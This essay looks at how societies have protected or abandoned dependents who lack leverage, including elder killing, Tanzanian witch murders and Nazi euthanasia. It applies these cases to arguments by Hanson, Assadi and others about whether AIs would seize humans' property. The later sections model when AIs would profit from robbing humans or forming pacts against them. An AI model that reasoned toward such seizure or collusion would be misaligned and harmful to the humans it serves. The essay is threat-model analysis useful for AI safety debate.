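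Simmons, in *Aging in Primitive Societies*, found no evidence that biology guarantees old people the care of their descendants. He thought their safety depended on young and old being useful to each other, and that they were in most danger once the young no longer needed them. Settled farming suited them best, because there was nearly always some lighter job to move on to. Inca law, for example, gave old people who were unfit for other work the job of scaring birds and rodents from the fields.

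Groups that moved camp were less able to keep supporting their old people, who travelled with the family until they could no longer keep up. Simmons reports that relatives who abandoned someone commonly left the person water, food, fuel and a lighted fire, so they evidently still cared about them.

### Able and decrepit elders

The anthropologist Anthony Glascock, working partly with Susan Feinman, used reports like these to record how a worldwide sample of non-industrial societies treated their old people. According to Sokolovsky, about a fifth of the societies killed some of them, and 84% treated some of them unsupportively in some way. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel 2005) draws on three such surveys, including Simmons's, and reports that over a third of societies hastened old people's deaths, including by abandoning them or withholding food.

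Many of these societies also treated old people well. Glascock explained this by separating old people who were still active from those he called decrepit, who struggled with basic tasks. These societies mainly killed or abandoned the decrepit. The same village might defer to a vigorous man of sixty and neglect him at seventy-five. This pattern is what we would expect if people support the old for what they can do. It is hard to reconcile with a general rule of repaying past contributors, since the decrepit had usually contributed for longest.

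*Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies* (Shalinsky and Glascock) describes such killing as an occasional response to conditions temporarily getting worse. It also reports that people first came to see the victim as an outsider, or as someone already leaving human society, and didn't regard the killing as murder. If so, these groups did have a norm against killing their own members, and they kept it through the crisis by no longer counting the victim as a member.

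All the percentages need caution. A society counts as one that kills its elders whether it does so every winter or did so once in living memory. Much of the evidence comes from short, puzzling remarks in reports on other subjects, and an informant may describe what custom prescribes, or repeat what is said about a disliked neighbouring tribe. Some cases are also hard to classify. TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* notes that an old person among the Chukchi of Siberia could ask to die. It isn't clear whether a coder should record that as killing, or how free someone was not to ask when food was short.

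### The Aché

The Aché of eastern Paraguay lived in the forest as nomadic hunters and gatherers until the 1970s. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado later interviewed many of them about every birth and death they could remember. In their book, *Ache Life History* (1996), one man said he used to kill old women who had grown weak, including his own aunts. Old men were more likely to walk away from the band and not come back. Aché people also killed some children, particularly orphans, and explained that nobody was left to look after them.

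The same people shared meat well beyond their own families. Michael Gurven and colleagues reported in 2000 that sick or injured Aché received food from others, and received more if they had been generous when healthy. An injured hunter would probably hunt again, but an old woman who couldn't keep up with the band would not recover, and her earlier work didn't save her. Deferred exchange and the hunter's compassion described by Petersen and colleagues both predict this difference.

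These reports are more reliable than most, because Hill and Hurtado could compare several people's memories of the same death and at least one killer described his own acts. Still, the anthropologists didn't see the killings, which had stopped before the interviews. The Aché were also under attack from Paraguayan settlers for much of the period people remembered. A band that has to flee has less time to wait for anyone, so the customs of those decades may have been harsher than earlier ones.

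### Witch killings in Tanzania

Edward Miguel's study covers 67 villages in Meatu, a poor farming district of Tanzania. Interviewers asked village officials about every drought, flood and murder between 1992 and 2002. The officials reported 65 murders of supposed witches and 68 other murders. Of the supposed witches whose details they gave, 96% were women, and the average age was 58.

Villagers can't affect rainfall, so Miguel could compare each village's years of drought or flood with its other years and attribute the difference to the weather. Villages with extreme rainfall had incomes about a quarter lower. They also had 0.085 more witch murders per year, against an overall average of 0.09, so such murders were about twice as common in bad years. Other murders didn't increase, so a general breakdown of order can't be the reason.

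The result is less certain than it first appears. Some bad years, such as the floods of 1998, hit much of the district at once. When Miguel controlled for whatever affected all the villages in a given year, the effect fell to 0.056 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14).

In a later survey in the district, 95% of respondents named causing a death as a common accusation against witches, and only 5% named causing a drought. Yet witch murders didn't rise in years of epidemics, which left incomes unchanged. Miguel concludes that lost income causes much of the killing, and that a sincere belief in witchcraft lets people do something they would otherwise find unbearable.

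A moderate loss of income seems to have been enough to prompt the murders. The families probably did not have to choose who would starve, since maize often cost only 11 US cents a kilogram and over 40% of the murders took place between May and July, when the new harvest was starting to come in.

Kinship gave these women little protection. Nearly all the victims (98%) had relatives in the village, and 87% lived with other people. Miguel's figures don't identify the killers, but residents and anthropologists say relatives are usually involved. A 70-year-old woman who had fled to a railway station said her children had begun to hate her after several deaths in the family. She escaped because a grandchild whispered that the others were about to kill her.

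The district had about as many old men as old women, but the men were rarely victims. Most of them sat on the village council of male elders, which gave their households a link to local power. Women moved to their husband's village when they married, so they grew old without siblings or childhood friends nearby. Old men are also stronger than old women on average. These differences in leverage explain the pattern of deaths much better than differences in need or past contribution.

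People thought witches could do great harm. This fear gave them a reason to treat a suspected witch carefully, as in the story of the turtle flipper, but it could also lead them to kill her. A frail woman couldn't defend herself, so killing her looked safer than appeasing her. Sokolovsky notes that across many societies, old people who give advice or run things tend to be treated well, while a reputation for transforming magical powers can put them at risk.

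Poverty alone can't explain the witch killings, because much of Tanzania is poor and dry, yet the Sukuma regions, where Meatu lies, have 12% of the country's population and two-thirds of its reported witch killings. Within the district, the effect of bad rainfall on killings was concentrated in villages where more people followed traditional religions, so bad rainfall and traditional beliefs both seem to have been necessary.

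Miguel suggests giving old women a pension to reduce witch killings. In South Africa's Northern Province, these killings fell sharply after a public pension arrived in the early 1990s, though much else changed in those years. If the pension was the cause, it gave grandmothers leverage by making their families depend on their income, which taxpayers elsewhere funded.

### Hunger in German asylums, 1914 to 1918

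During the First World War, about 70,000 more patients died in Germany's psychiatric asylums than peacetime death rates would predict, according to the historian Heinz Faulstich. Most died of hunger or of diseases such as tuberculosis that hunger made worse, though there was no plan to kill them.

The British naval blockade and poor harvests left the whole country short of food, and official rations were too small to live on for long. Healthy people supplemented them by buying on the black market, taking trains to the countryside to barter with farmers, or growing vegetables. Asylum patients couldn't leave the building, so they had to survive on what the institution received, and institutions had much lower priority for food than soldiers and armaments workers.

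In 1920 Karl Bonhoeffer, who chaired the German psychiatrists' association, told its members that they had watched their patients starve in large numbers and had almost come to approve, because they thought the sacrifice might keep healthy people alive. Few people with any influence had insisted that the patients be fed, though nobody had decided that they should die.

Around 45,000 asylum patients died in France between 1940 and 1944, mostly from hunger and without any order to kill them. The patients gained no leverage of their own between 1941 and 1943, but psychiatrists with access to a minister lobbied the government for more food. In December 1942 it granted patients extra rations, and the death rate fell afterwards. Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen describes the episode in *L'Hécatombe des fous* (2007).

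### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued in a pamphlet for killing people whose lives they considered worthless. Hoche called such people "ballast" and calculated that each person then classed as an "idiot" cost 1,300 marks a year to keep. The Nazi government later spread the same idea through posters, films and schoolbooks, and called disabled people "useless eaters" in its propaganda. In one arithmetic book, pupils had to calculate how many houses, at 15,000 marks each, could have been built with the six million marks spent on an asylum.

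Under this argument, whether a person should live depends on what they produce minus the resources needed to support them. This turns the bleak prediction at the beginning of this report into a recommendation.

In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising doctors to kill incurable patients, and backdated it to the first day of the war. Officials in Berlin then sent every asylum a form for each long-term patient, with questions about what work the patient did and who came to visit. Doctors who had never met the patients decided from these forms who should die, and buses took those selected to one of six institutions with gas chambers.

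| Killing | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Children's wards, 1939–45 | at least 5,000 |
| Gas chambers for asylum patients, January 1940 to August 1941 | 70,273 (the organisers' own count) |
| German and Austrian asylums after August 1941, by hunger, drugs and neglect | about 90,000 |
| Concentration camp prisoners whom the programme's doctors selected, from 1941 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Patients in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union | about 40,000, very uncertain |

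Estimates of the total run from about 200,000 to 300,000, depending on which deaths historians include.

Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and colleagues later analysed about 3,000 surviving patient files and found that the ability to do useful work mattered most for survival. Past contribution also mattered. Under guidelines from early 1941, assessors had to be cautious with senile patients and exempt some veterans of the First World War. In July of that year, while the gas chambers were still running, the government raised public pensions and gave pensioners health insurance. The organisers had Jewish patients killed regardless of whether they could work or what they had contributed.

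The same regime that murdered people who couldn't produce treated most retired workers rather well. Retirees were numerous, had a record of contributions, and had children the regime needed as factory workers and soldiers.

### Protest, and what followed the halt

The organisers tried to keep the killings secret. Families received letters with invented causes of death, some of them obviously false, such as appendicitis in a patient who had no appendix. People near the killing centres saw buses arrive full and leave empty. Relatives wrote to asylums and ministries, and some took patients home in time. In July 1940 Theophil Wurm, the Protestant bishop of Württemberg, protested to the interior minister.

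That same month Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg who supervised the guardians of several hundred patients, complained to the justice minister. He reported one of the programme's leaders for murder and forbade asylums to move his wards without his consent. Killing patients was still murder under German law, since Hitler had refused to pass a law allowing it, but nobody enforced the prohibition. The ministry pushed Kreyssig into retirement, and in April 1941 it told senior judges and prosecutors to send any complaints to Berlin.

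On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, attacked the killings from the pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could go on to kill invalids, soldiers who came home disabled, and everyone else once they grew old. This appeal to the fear of being next suited a congregation with sons at the front. Copies of the sermon spread across the country. Three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassing of asylum patients to stop.

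Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the suspension of the killings. The organisers had just reached their target of around 70,000 deaths, and may have stopped for that reason. But Nazi leaders who wanted Galen hanged decided against it because they feared losing the support of Catholics in the region for the rest of the war. Galen's congregation could work and fight, and that leverage protected him and may have protected some patients for a while.

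The killing continued less visibly, with doctors and nurses giving patients overdoses of sedatives or letting them starve. In November 1942 the Bavarian government told its asylums to feed patients who worked at the expense of those who didn't. Killing in the children's wards had never stopped. In Kaufbeuren, staff killed a four-year-old boy on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered and with American troops already in the town.

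Galen's argument was most effective when the public knew about the killings, because people could then imagine a bus coming for their own father. It had less force when patients died in distant wards and their deaths were falsely recorded as pneumonia, because the public could not see that they had been killed.

### Which protections were missing

| | Votes | Kin | Publicity | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
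| Aché elders | no elections | close by, and sometimes the killers | the band knew | none |
| Old women in Meatu | could vote, but politicians feared siding with "witches" | close by, and often involved | the village knew | 7 convictions from 1,622 arrests in the 1970s and 1980s |
| German patients, 1914–18 | no national election during the war | often far away and hungry themselves | little, under censorship | no obvious crime to try |
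| German patients, 1939–45 | no free elections | often far away and deceived | secret at first, then widespread rumour | one judge resisted |

None of the four cases in the table had a working court or a vote that the powerful had reason to fear. This is consistent with the idea that leverage protects people, but the cases differ in too many ways to show which protection matters most. Many societies that looked after their old people well also lacked courts and elections.

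Having relatives nearby helped, but not consistently. German patients with regular visitors seem to have been somewhat safer, partly because someone would ask questions. But in 1920 Ewald Meltzer, who ran a children's asylum in Saxony and opposed Binding and Hoche, asked parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts declared the child incurable. Of the 162 who replied, 119 said yes, and several wanted the doctors to do it without telling them. Attachment can keep a family caring for decades, as many of these parents' letters also suggested, but exhaustion and poverty can overcome it, leaving nobody to watch over the person.

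Publicity protects potential victims only if the public opposes killing them, so it had opposite effects in Germany and Tanzania. Word of the killings embarrassed the Nazi government because many Germans thought they were wrong. In Meatu, Tanzania, village officials talked quite openly to the interviewers because much of the community regarded killing a witch as a public service.

Several of these cases involved shortage, but it wasn't decisive. Hunger in Germany was far worse in 1917 than in 1940, when the gassing began. Latvia's parliament cut old-age pensions in a severe slump but not disability pensions. In the worst cases, one household or institution controlled whether the person ate, no outsider both objected and had the power to intervene, and the people in charge had come to see the person as something other than a full member of the community, whether a witch, nearly a ghost or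 ballast. The first two conditions were enough in the asylums of 1914 to 1918.

### Seeing mostly the survivors

Evidence about support for the weak comes disproportionately from groups that provided it. The Cova Negra child's ear bone is that of a six-year-old because somebody kept the child alive to that age. A band that abandoned such children at birth would have left almost no evidence of having done so.

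Suppose one severely disabled child in 20 reaches the age of six in groups that provide care, and one in 1,000 in groups that don't. If only a tenth of groups provide care, about 85% of these six-year-olds will come from those groups. An archaeologist who found only their bones could reasonably conclude that some groups cared for disabled children, but would be wrong to conclude that most did.

Surveys about who deserves support and studies of pension politics come mostly from rich democracies that have been peaceful for decades, where supporting a disabled stranger costs each taxpayer very little. This bias matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how far to rely on such care, but it doesn't refute the argument under examination, which needs only one clear case.

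Countries can also move between care and abandonment. In 1910 Germany had one of the world's oldest public pension schemes and a large network of asylums, many of them run by churches. A researcher listing societies that supported people with nothing to trade would have put Germany near the top.

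## The argument that AIs would treat humans as we treat retirees

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably in a world where machines do all the work, for much the same reasons that retirees live safely among workers now. On this view, humans would be safe even if AIs neither needed their work nor felt affection for them, as long as each AI feared what might happen to itself once someone had robbed a weak group and got away with it.

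### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, points out that everyone else could kill today's retirees and stop supporting them. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The rest of society could agree to kill or enslave retirees and take what they own.
2. Coordinating such an attack is expensive, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile.
3. Each attack would make the next one easier to coordinate, so the attackers would have more reason to fear becoming victims themselves.
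4. Retirees have ties throughout society. They would hear of the plan early, and could retaliate against the people proposing it, suggest a different victim or fight back. Their deaths would also hurt people who love them, do business with them or think such killing is wrong.
5. These costs explain why people leave retirees alone.
6. AIs that lived under the same law as humans would face the same costs.
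7. So AIs would have no more reason to kill humans than people now have to kill retirees.

Hanson attaches conditions to step 6. The AIs must stay well integrated into human society and gain power gradually and peacefully. They must also respect the law that keeps the peace among humans and use it to keep the peace among themselves.

The conditions go back to a 1994 essay by Hanson about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and thought it might be unwise to banish them to space, tax them especially heavily or treat them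 as property.

The Nazi killings fit step 4 quite well, since asylum patients lived apart from everyone else and retirees didn't. The killings fit step 3 less well, because fear of being next didn't stop officials from starting to kill patients and only became a political problem around the time of Galen's sermon.

The protection Hanson describes is also more limited than it first appears. A retiree who lives on savings needs other people to leave her property alone, but a retiree with a pay-as-you-go pension needs them to keep handing over part of their wages. The fear of being next is mainly a reason to leave other people's property alone. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, accepts that human income would have to come from assets such as shares, patents and land, and that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. A disabled man who owns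 nothing would still depend on someone's willingness to pay for him.

Most of that essay is about emulations, or uploads. Hanson expects them to crowd into a few cities while retired humans control most of the rest of the Earth and live on their investments. After a career that feels to them like a century or two, emulations would become too inflexible to compete with younger minds and would retire to a slower life. Retired emulations would face the same dangers as retired humans and would be their allies. The main danger would be war or revolution among the emulations, which would think roughly a thousand times faster than people and so could fit a few thousand years of history into a few calendar years.

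Emulations are copies of particular people, so they would presumably inherit human feelings about old people, but ordinary AI systems may not. In 2016 Hanson expected ordinary AI to take two to four centuries to take over nearly all jobs. Progress since then has been far faster than he expected, which makes it harder to rely on the condition that change be gradual.

### Law or kindness

Retirees are a poor test of Hanson's theory because most people like them. Workers may spare retirees because they fear the precedent that harming them would set, because they sympathize with them, or because they don't want to look cruel.

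Among many agents, even ones with no sympathy at all, law works like a standing promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is attacked, so a strong robber faces a much stronger group. If a powerful AI without sympathy faced only one person, it would seem to have a reason to rob her whenever her property was worth more than the AI would lose by the theft, including anything she might have produced with that property.

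Two things unrelated to human nature help keep that promise in place. One is the difficulty of organising a majority in secret. If everyone the plotters approach has a 1% chance of reporting them, a plot that needs 20 recruits has an 82% chance of staying secret, but one that needs 500 has less than a 1% chance. Anyone they approach also risks punishment for keeping quiet. The other is the precedent that a successful robbery would set. Everyone would have more reason to expect others to join the next one, and many of the original robbers couldn't be sure which side of it they would be on. Some may feel safe, but the plotters would have to form a majority from those people alone.

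Compassion and conformity might be unique to humans, or at least stronger in them than in AIs. Most people wouldn't rob a helpless minority even if they knew that everything would go back to normal the next day. Conformity keeps people loyal to existing rules, though once enough people had defected, it could make the rest follow faster. AIs might be more conformist than people or less, and many copies of one model might reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

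Studying people who lack empathy doesn't settle how much support for dependents relies on compassion, because sociopaths live among compassionate people who enforce the rules. Groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing are a better test. Ephram Nestor, a former Communist, belonged to one, and Congress passed a law that took away his pension. Other American pensioners had little to fear from the precedent, since they hadn't been Communists. The dead are better protected, because courts carry out the wills even of people nobody liked, who can no longer retaliate. Courts presumably do this in part because the living want their own wills respected, and heirs also have a strong interest in the matter. So the law does seem to protect some people nobody cares about, but unevenly.

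### A place to stop

Robbing one group is more likely to frighten others if there is no clear place to stop. If a majority robbed everyone taller than 180 centimetres, people of 179 centimetres would worry that the cut-off would be lowered. But if AIs robbed all humans and no AIs, the remaining AIs might regard it as a special case that didn't threaten them.

A clear line between AIs and humans also makes a plot against humans easier to start. Each AI would expect the others to side with it, so it would have less fear of being punished for joining. AIs could form this expectation without exchanging incriminating messages.

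In many of the societies that killed their old or disabled members, people first came to see the victims as outsiders. Humans would be outsiders to AIs from the start. The division between humans and AIs would be less clear in a world with many kinds of AI, emulations, and people who had partly merged with machines, especially if they formed friendships and did business with each other. Separate laws for humans and AIs would establish that division in advance.

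### AIs that expect to become obsolete

The fear of being next would apply to AIs only if they could one day be in the position humans are in. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that they could. Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own property, so that they come to depend on the same property system as humans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar case in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, arguing that once AIs outcompete people at everything, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

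Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Some people in those states care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would worry about their own property and stop working and investing. Something like this happened in Russia after 1918, when the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned grain. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain the whole decline.

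In the AXRP interview, Filan replies that property rights are useful because they get productive agents to work and invest. Humans who produce nothing have no work to withhold, so AIs could rob them without losing any output, as long as the AIs still felt safe.

Assadi therefore imagines three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing ability. If the Bs and Cs helped to rob humans, the As would see that they were now the weakest group. Filan thinks the AIs could rob only those who do no valuable work. Robbing the As would be a mistake because they still do some, whereas humans do none. Assadi answers that the As will also become useless one day and will still own whatever they have saved, so a rule that those who don't work may not eat would be bad for them, as it is for anyone who plans to retire.

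This is deferred exchange with restraint in place of payment. Each generation of AIs leaves the previous owners alone in the hope that its successors will leave it alone in turn. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, that generation would have no such reason for restraint, so neither would the one before it, and so on back to the first, as in the pension game.

Filan questions whether AIs would expect to become obsolete. Their makers might design them for continual upgrading, which is much harder to do with an evolved brain. Assadi asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too, perhaps after becoming emulations. Filan also suggests that AI progress might end once engineers had got all they could out of each atom. Assadi thinks that is far off, and adds that even a perfectly efficient AI could lose its job when fashions changed, as the best maker of one kind of children's bracelet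 might if another kind became popular. I find the point about upgrades more serious, because an AI that can buy its successor's abilities has no reason to identify with owners who can't.

AIs might also want to retire, and would then need the rule even without further progress. Assadi has no idea whether they would want to, and his argument doesn't depend on it. People retire mainly because they get old and tired, and a company building an AI worker would prefer one that didn't want to stop. Assadi is also cautious about the whole comparison, saying that he doesn't "want to rest too much on human retirees as an analogy" because people have special norms about the old.

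Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hesitate to rob humans. Suppose the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages because their own savings no longer looked safe. Filan replies that the best AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, whereas conquerors of Alaska couldn't use the land to copy themselves. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small, cheap AIs will always suit some simple, repetitive jobs, so the best AIs would just have to build more small ones.

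Filan's most awkward counterexample is that humans could spare pigs to set a good precedent for future AIs, but don't. Assadi answers that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge them, whereas every AI will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan thinks that most people who work on AI risk, who have certainly thought about stronger AIs, still aren't vegetarian. The fear of setting a bad precedent seems weak when the victim belongs to another species and the possible punishment is decades away.

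### A bargain with people who still work

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They expect advanced AIs to pursue goals that humans don't share, which puts the two sides in strategic competition. They argue that property and contract rights would let humans and AIs make many small trades, and that the value of future trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

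Humans and AIs can still gain from trade even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or inspect 100 buildings in a day, while a person can write one program or inspect ten buildings. For each building it inspects, the AI gives up writing one program, while the person gives up only a tenth of a program. If the AI writes half a program for her in exchange for each inspection, both of them gain. But her earnings may not cover her food and rent, and the AI may prefer to use the land she lives on for something else.

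In a discussion of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs would soon own everything. One of the two replied that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage at producing some goods. If they do, humans would still have some productive leverage, like a healthy 67-year-old who minds the grandchildren. Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to hire humans, while his own version of the argument has to work even if humans are "pure rentiers", living entirely off what they own. Only in Assadi's version are humans in a position like that of a frail retiree.

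### Three reasons to spare the old

Critics of the comparison give three reasons why young people don't pass a law to kill the retired and share out their property: young people want to retire one day, they love their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against people who have spent a lifetime accumulating power. They think only the difficulty of organising might apply to AIs, and that very intelligent AIs would soon overcome it.

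Assadi tries to restore the first of these reasons with a succession of AI generations, in which the expectation of becoming obsolete replaces the wish to retire. Neither Hanson nor Assadi offers a substitute for love for parents, and the evidence on family care suggests that this is a large loss.

The critics add that AIs could get rid of humans without breaking any property law. Suppose a woman lives in a flat she owns, on a site that would earn $1 million a year if it housed servers, and a new tax takes the full rental value of all land. She would owe $1 million a year to stay in her home. She couldn't sell it for a good price either, because nobody pays much for land when the tax takes all the rent. An AI running servers on the same site could easily pay the tax. The law treats both owners alike, but in effect it draws Filan's line between those who are economically useful and those who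 aren't.

Defenders of the comparison reply that other AIs could do the same to whoever voted for the tax, and that groups don't always do what would benefit them. They point out that human societies tolerate the Amish, but this is a weak example because the Amish farm, build furniture and can vote. Defenders also argue that people don't have to produce anything to benefit from growth, since anyone who owns a broad range of shares gets richer as the economy does. This argument is better, but it applies only to people who own shares, and only while taxes leave them enough to live on.

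The underlying disagreement is about when secure property rights benefit everyone. Defenders of the argument think they do if nobody can be sure who will be powerful later, and if the AIs either dislike risk or gain a lot from investing, specialising and trading with each other. Critics ask how much risk and how much gain this would require.

### How frightened the AIs would have to be

The following calculation is only an illustration that no one in this debate has proposed. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and many identical AIs own the rest equally. The AIs can take the humans' share at no cost and divide it among themselves, but doing so sets a precedent that gives each AI an extra chance *q* of later losing everything. The AIs are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average wealth.

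If there are 100 units of wealth, 100 AIs and humans own 2%, each AI has 0.98 units. After the seizure it has 1 unit. If the added risk is 2%, its average wealth is 0.98 again, so it has gained nothing. In general, seizure fails to pay when

(1 − *q*) × 1 < 1 − *h*, which means *q* > *h*.

So the added risk has to exceed the share of wealth that humans own, though a smaller risk would deter AIs that dislike risk. The last column is for an AI whose wellbeing is the square root of its wealth, as in the earlier examples about food.

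| Share that humans own | Added risk that stops risk-neutral AIs | Added risk that stops cautious AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |

When humans own a small share, this condition is much easier to meet than the 62% threshold in the pension game, because an AI gives up far less by leaving 2% of the world's wealth alone than by giving 4 of its 9 units of food to a stranger. The condition would be even easier to meet if seizing the wealth destroyed some of it. If the seizure destroyed 1% of all wealth, an added risk of about 1% would be enough to protect humans who owned 2%.

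By the same calculation, humans would be in most danger if AIs became strong enough to seize property while humans still owned most of it. Humans now own practically everything, and AIs own nothing. An AI with no property can't be deterred by the risk of losing it, which is Assadi's main reason for letting AIs own things. As AIs accumulate wealth, the human share falls, and AIs need less fear of losing their own property to be deterred from seizing it. That is why Hanson's condition of gradual change matters so much, although even a slow transition would have to pass through the years when humans owned half.

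Inequality among AIs complicates the result. Suppose humans own 2% of all wealth, weaker AIs own 38% and the strongest AIs own 60%. Taking only the humans' share would make the strongest AIs about 3% richer, so the weaker AIs could deter it with a strike that cost the strongest AIs slightly more than that. But taking everything from both groups would make the strongest AIs two-thirds richer, and resistance would have to destroy at least 40% of all wealth to deter that. As Hanson says, a group has to be large enough to be worth robbing. Humans alone might be too small, but humans and the weaker AIs together might be large enough.

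### One dominant AI, or many that trust each other

If a single AI became stronger than everyone else combined, no one could threaten it, so the added risk *q* would be zero. The AI would gain by taking the humans' property, however little they owned, unless the seizure cost more than the property was worth.

The small size of humans' share wouldn't protect them in that case. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to people who expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy by letting sunlight reach Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky notes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Hanson could reply that Arnault doesn't steal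 $77 from people either, but Arnault lives under a state that can imprison him, and a single dominant AI wouldn't.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses all of civilisation, but puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at only 5 to 10%. Assadi reasons that AI progress has so far relied on more chips and data, and an explosion that fast would leave no time to build many chips or gather much new data from the world.

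Several AIs that could make binding agreements would be almost as dangerous as a single AI, because they could agree to rob humans and never each other. But Assadi points out that even perfectly rational parties can struggle to make such agreements, since they may hide what they know or be unable to bind their future selves. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even when their internals are visible. They could build a "treaty bot" together to enforce the agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. So Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly.

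In the illustration, though, the AIs don't need to coordinate perfectly to gain from robbing humans. If humans own 2%, risk-neutral AIs would gain from a pact to rob them even if each AI had a 1% chance of being betrayed. If humans own 0.1%, the AIs would have to be more than 99.9% confident that the pact would hold. Humans are therefore safer with a small stake than a large one when the AIs coordinate imperfectly.

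Assadi doubts that those who are better at coordinating usually rob those who are worse at it. Amazon understands contracts and organisation far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi agrees with the researcher Katja Grace that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't talk to them. If they could, ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes. AIs, by contrast, will be able to talk to humans. However, being able to talk doesn't give humans anything to sell, and a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller.

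Historical cases partly support the conditions in Hanson's argument. Assadi's clearest case of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out is 19th-century Tasmania. British colonists there killed much of the Aboriginal population and removed most of the survivors to a settlement, where they gradually died out. The two societies had met suddenly, shared no legal system and differed enormously in power. In India, by contrast, some royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule.

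The Cherokees are a harder case for Hanson. They had signed treaties with the American government and many had taken up the settled farming it encouraged, but in the 1830s it took their land and forced them to move west. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them became more costly. The government may well have faced costlier wars as a result. But the white settlers who moved onto Cherokee farms had little reason to fear that they would be next, since everyone could tell settlers from Native Americans.

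## What could take the place of votes, kinship and norms with AI systems

Hanson and Assadi's arguments rely on law and property, which mainly protect people who own something. Retirees and disabled people today also rely on votes, relatives and other people's sense of what is right. If AI took over most jobs, everyone who lives by working would need substitutes for these protections.

Which substitutes could work depends on who holds power. A few people might control the AI systems, in which case everyone else would face humans who no longer needed them. Or nobody might control the systems, and all humans, including the former owners, would face machines that didn't need people.

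### States that don't need their taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their people largely because they needed them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because every economy, army and tax office has depended on people. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. If AI gradually replaced human work, people would lose this influence and their deliberate influence would weaken too, even if no AI system rebelled.

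Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare a future state that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource such as oil. A government with oil doesn't need productive citizens to tax, so it has less reason to build schools and hospitals. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the Norwegian or Saudi share, with AI companies in place of oil, as a sign that the curse had begun.

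Real rentier states differ enormously in how they treat their citizens:

| | Income from resources | What happened to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | just over $8,000 per person, 1995–2014 | child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
| Equatorial Guinea | about the same as Oman | child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 263 in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |
| Norway | about 30% of state revenue | a public fund worth over $300,000 per person |
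| Democratic Republic of the Congo | about a third of state revenue | 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |

The Congo is a weak test because it has had decades of war and most of its mineral wealth is still in the ground. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. They had similar resource income per person, and each spent decades under one autocrat. Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so the difference between the two countries must have another cause.

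Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose figures Drago and Laine use, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power there in 1970, during a rebellion in the south. Norwegians, by contrast, had votes, and their country had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not.

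This evidence contradicts the claim that a state looks after people only while it needs their work. It fits the weaker claim that citizens need some leverage to keep that support, since Omanis could rebel and Norwegians could vote. None of the four countries is a clear case of a government that kept supporting people who had no leverage.

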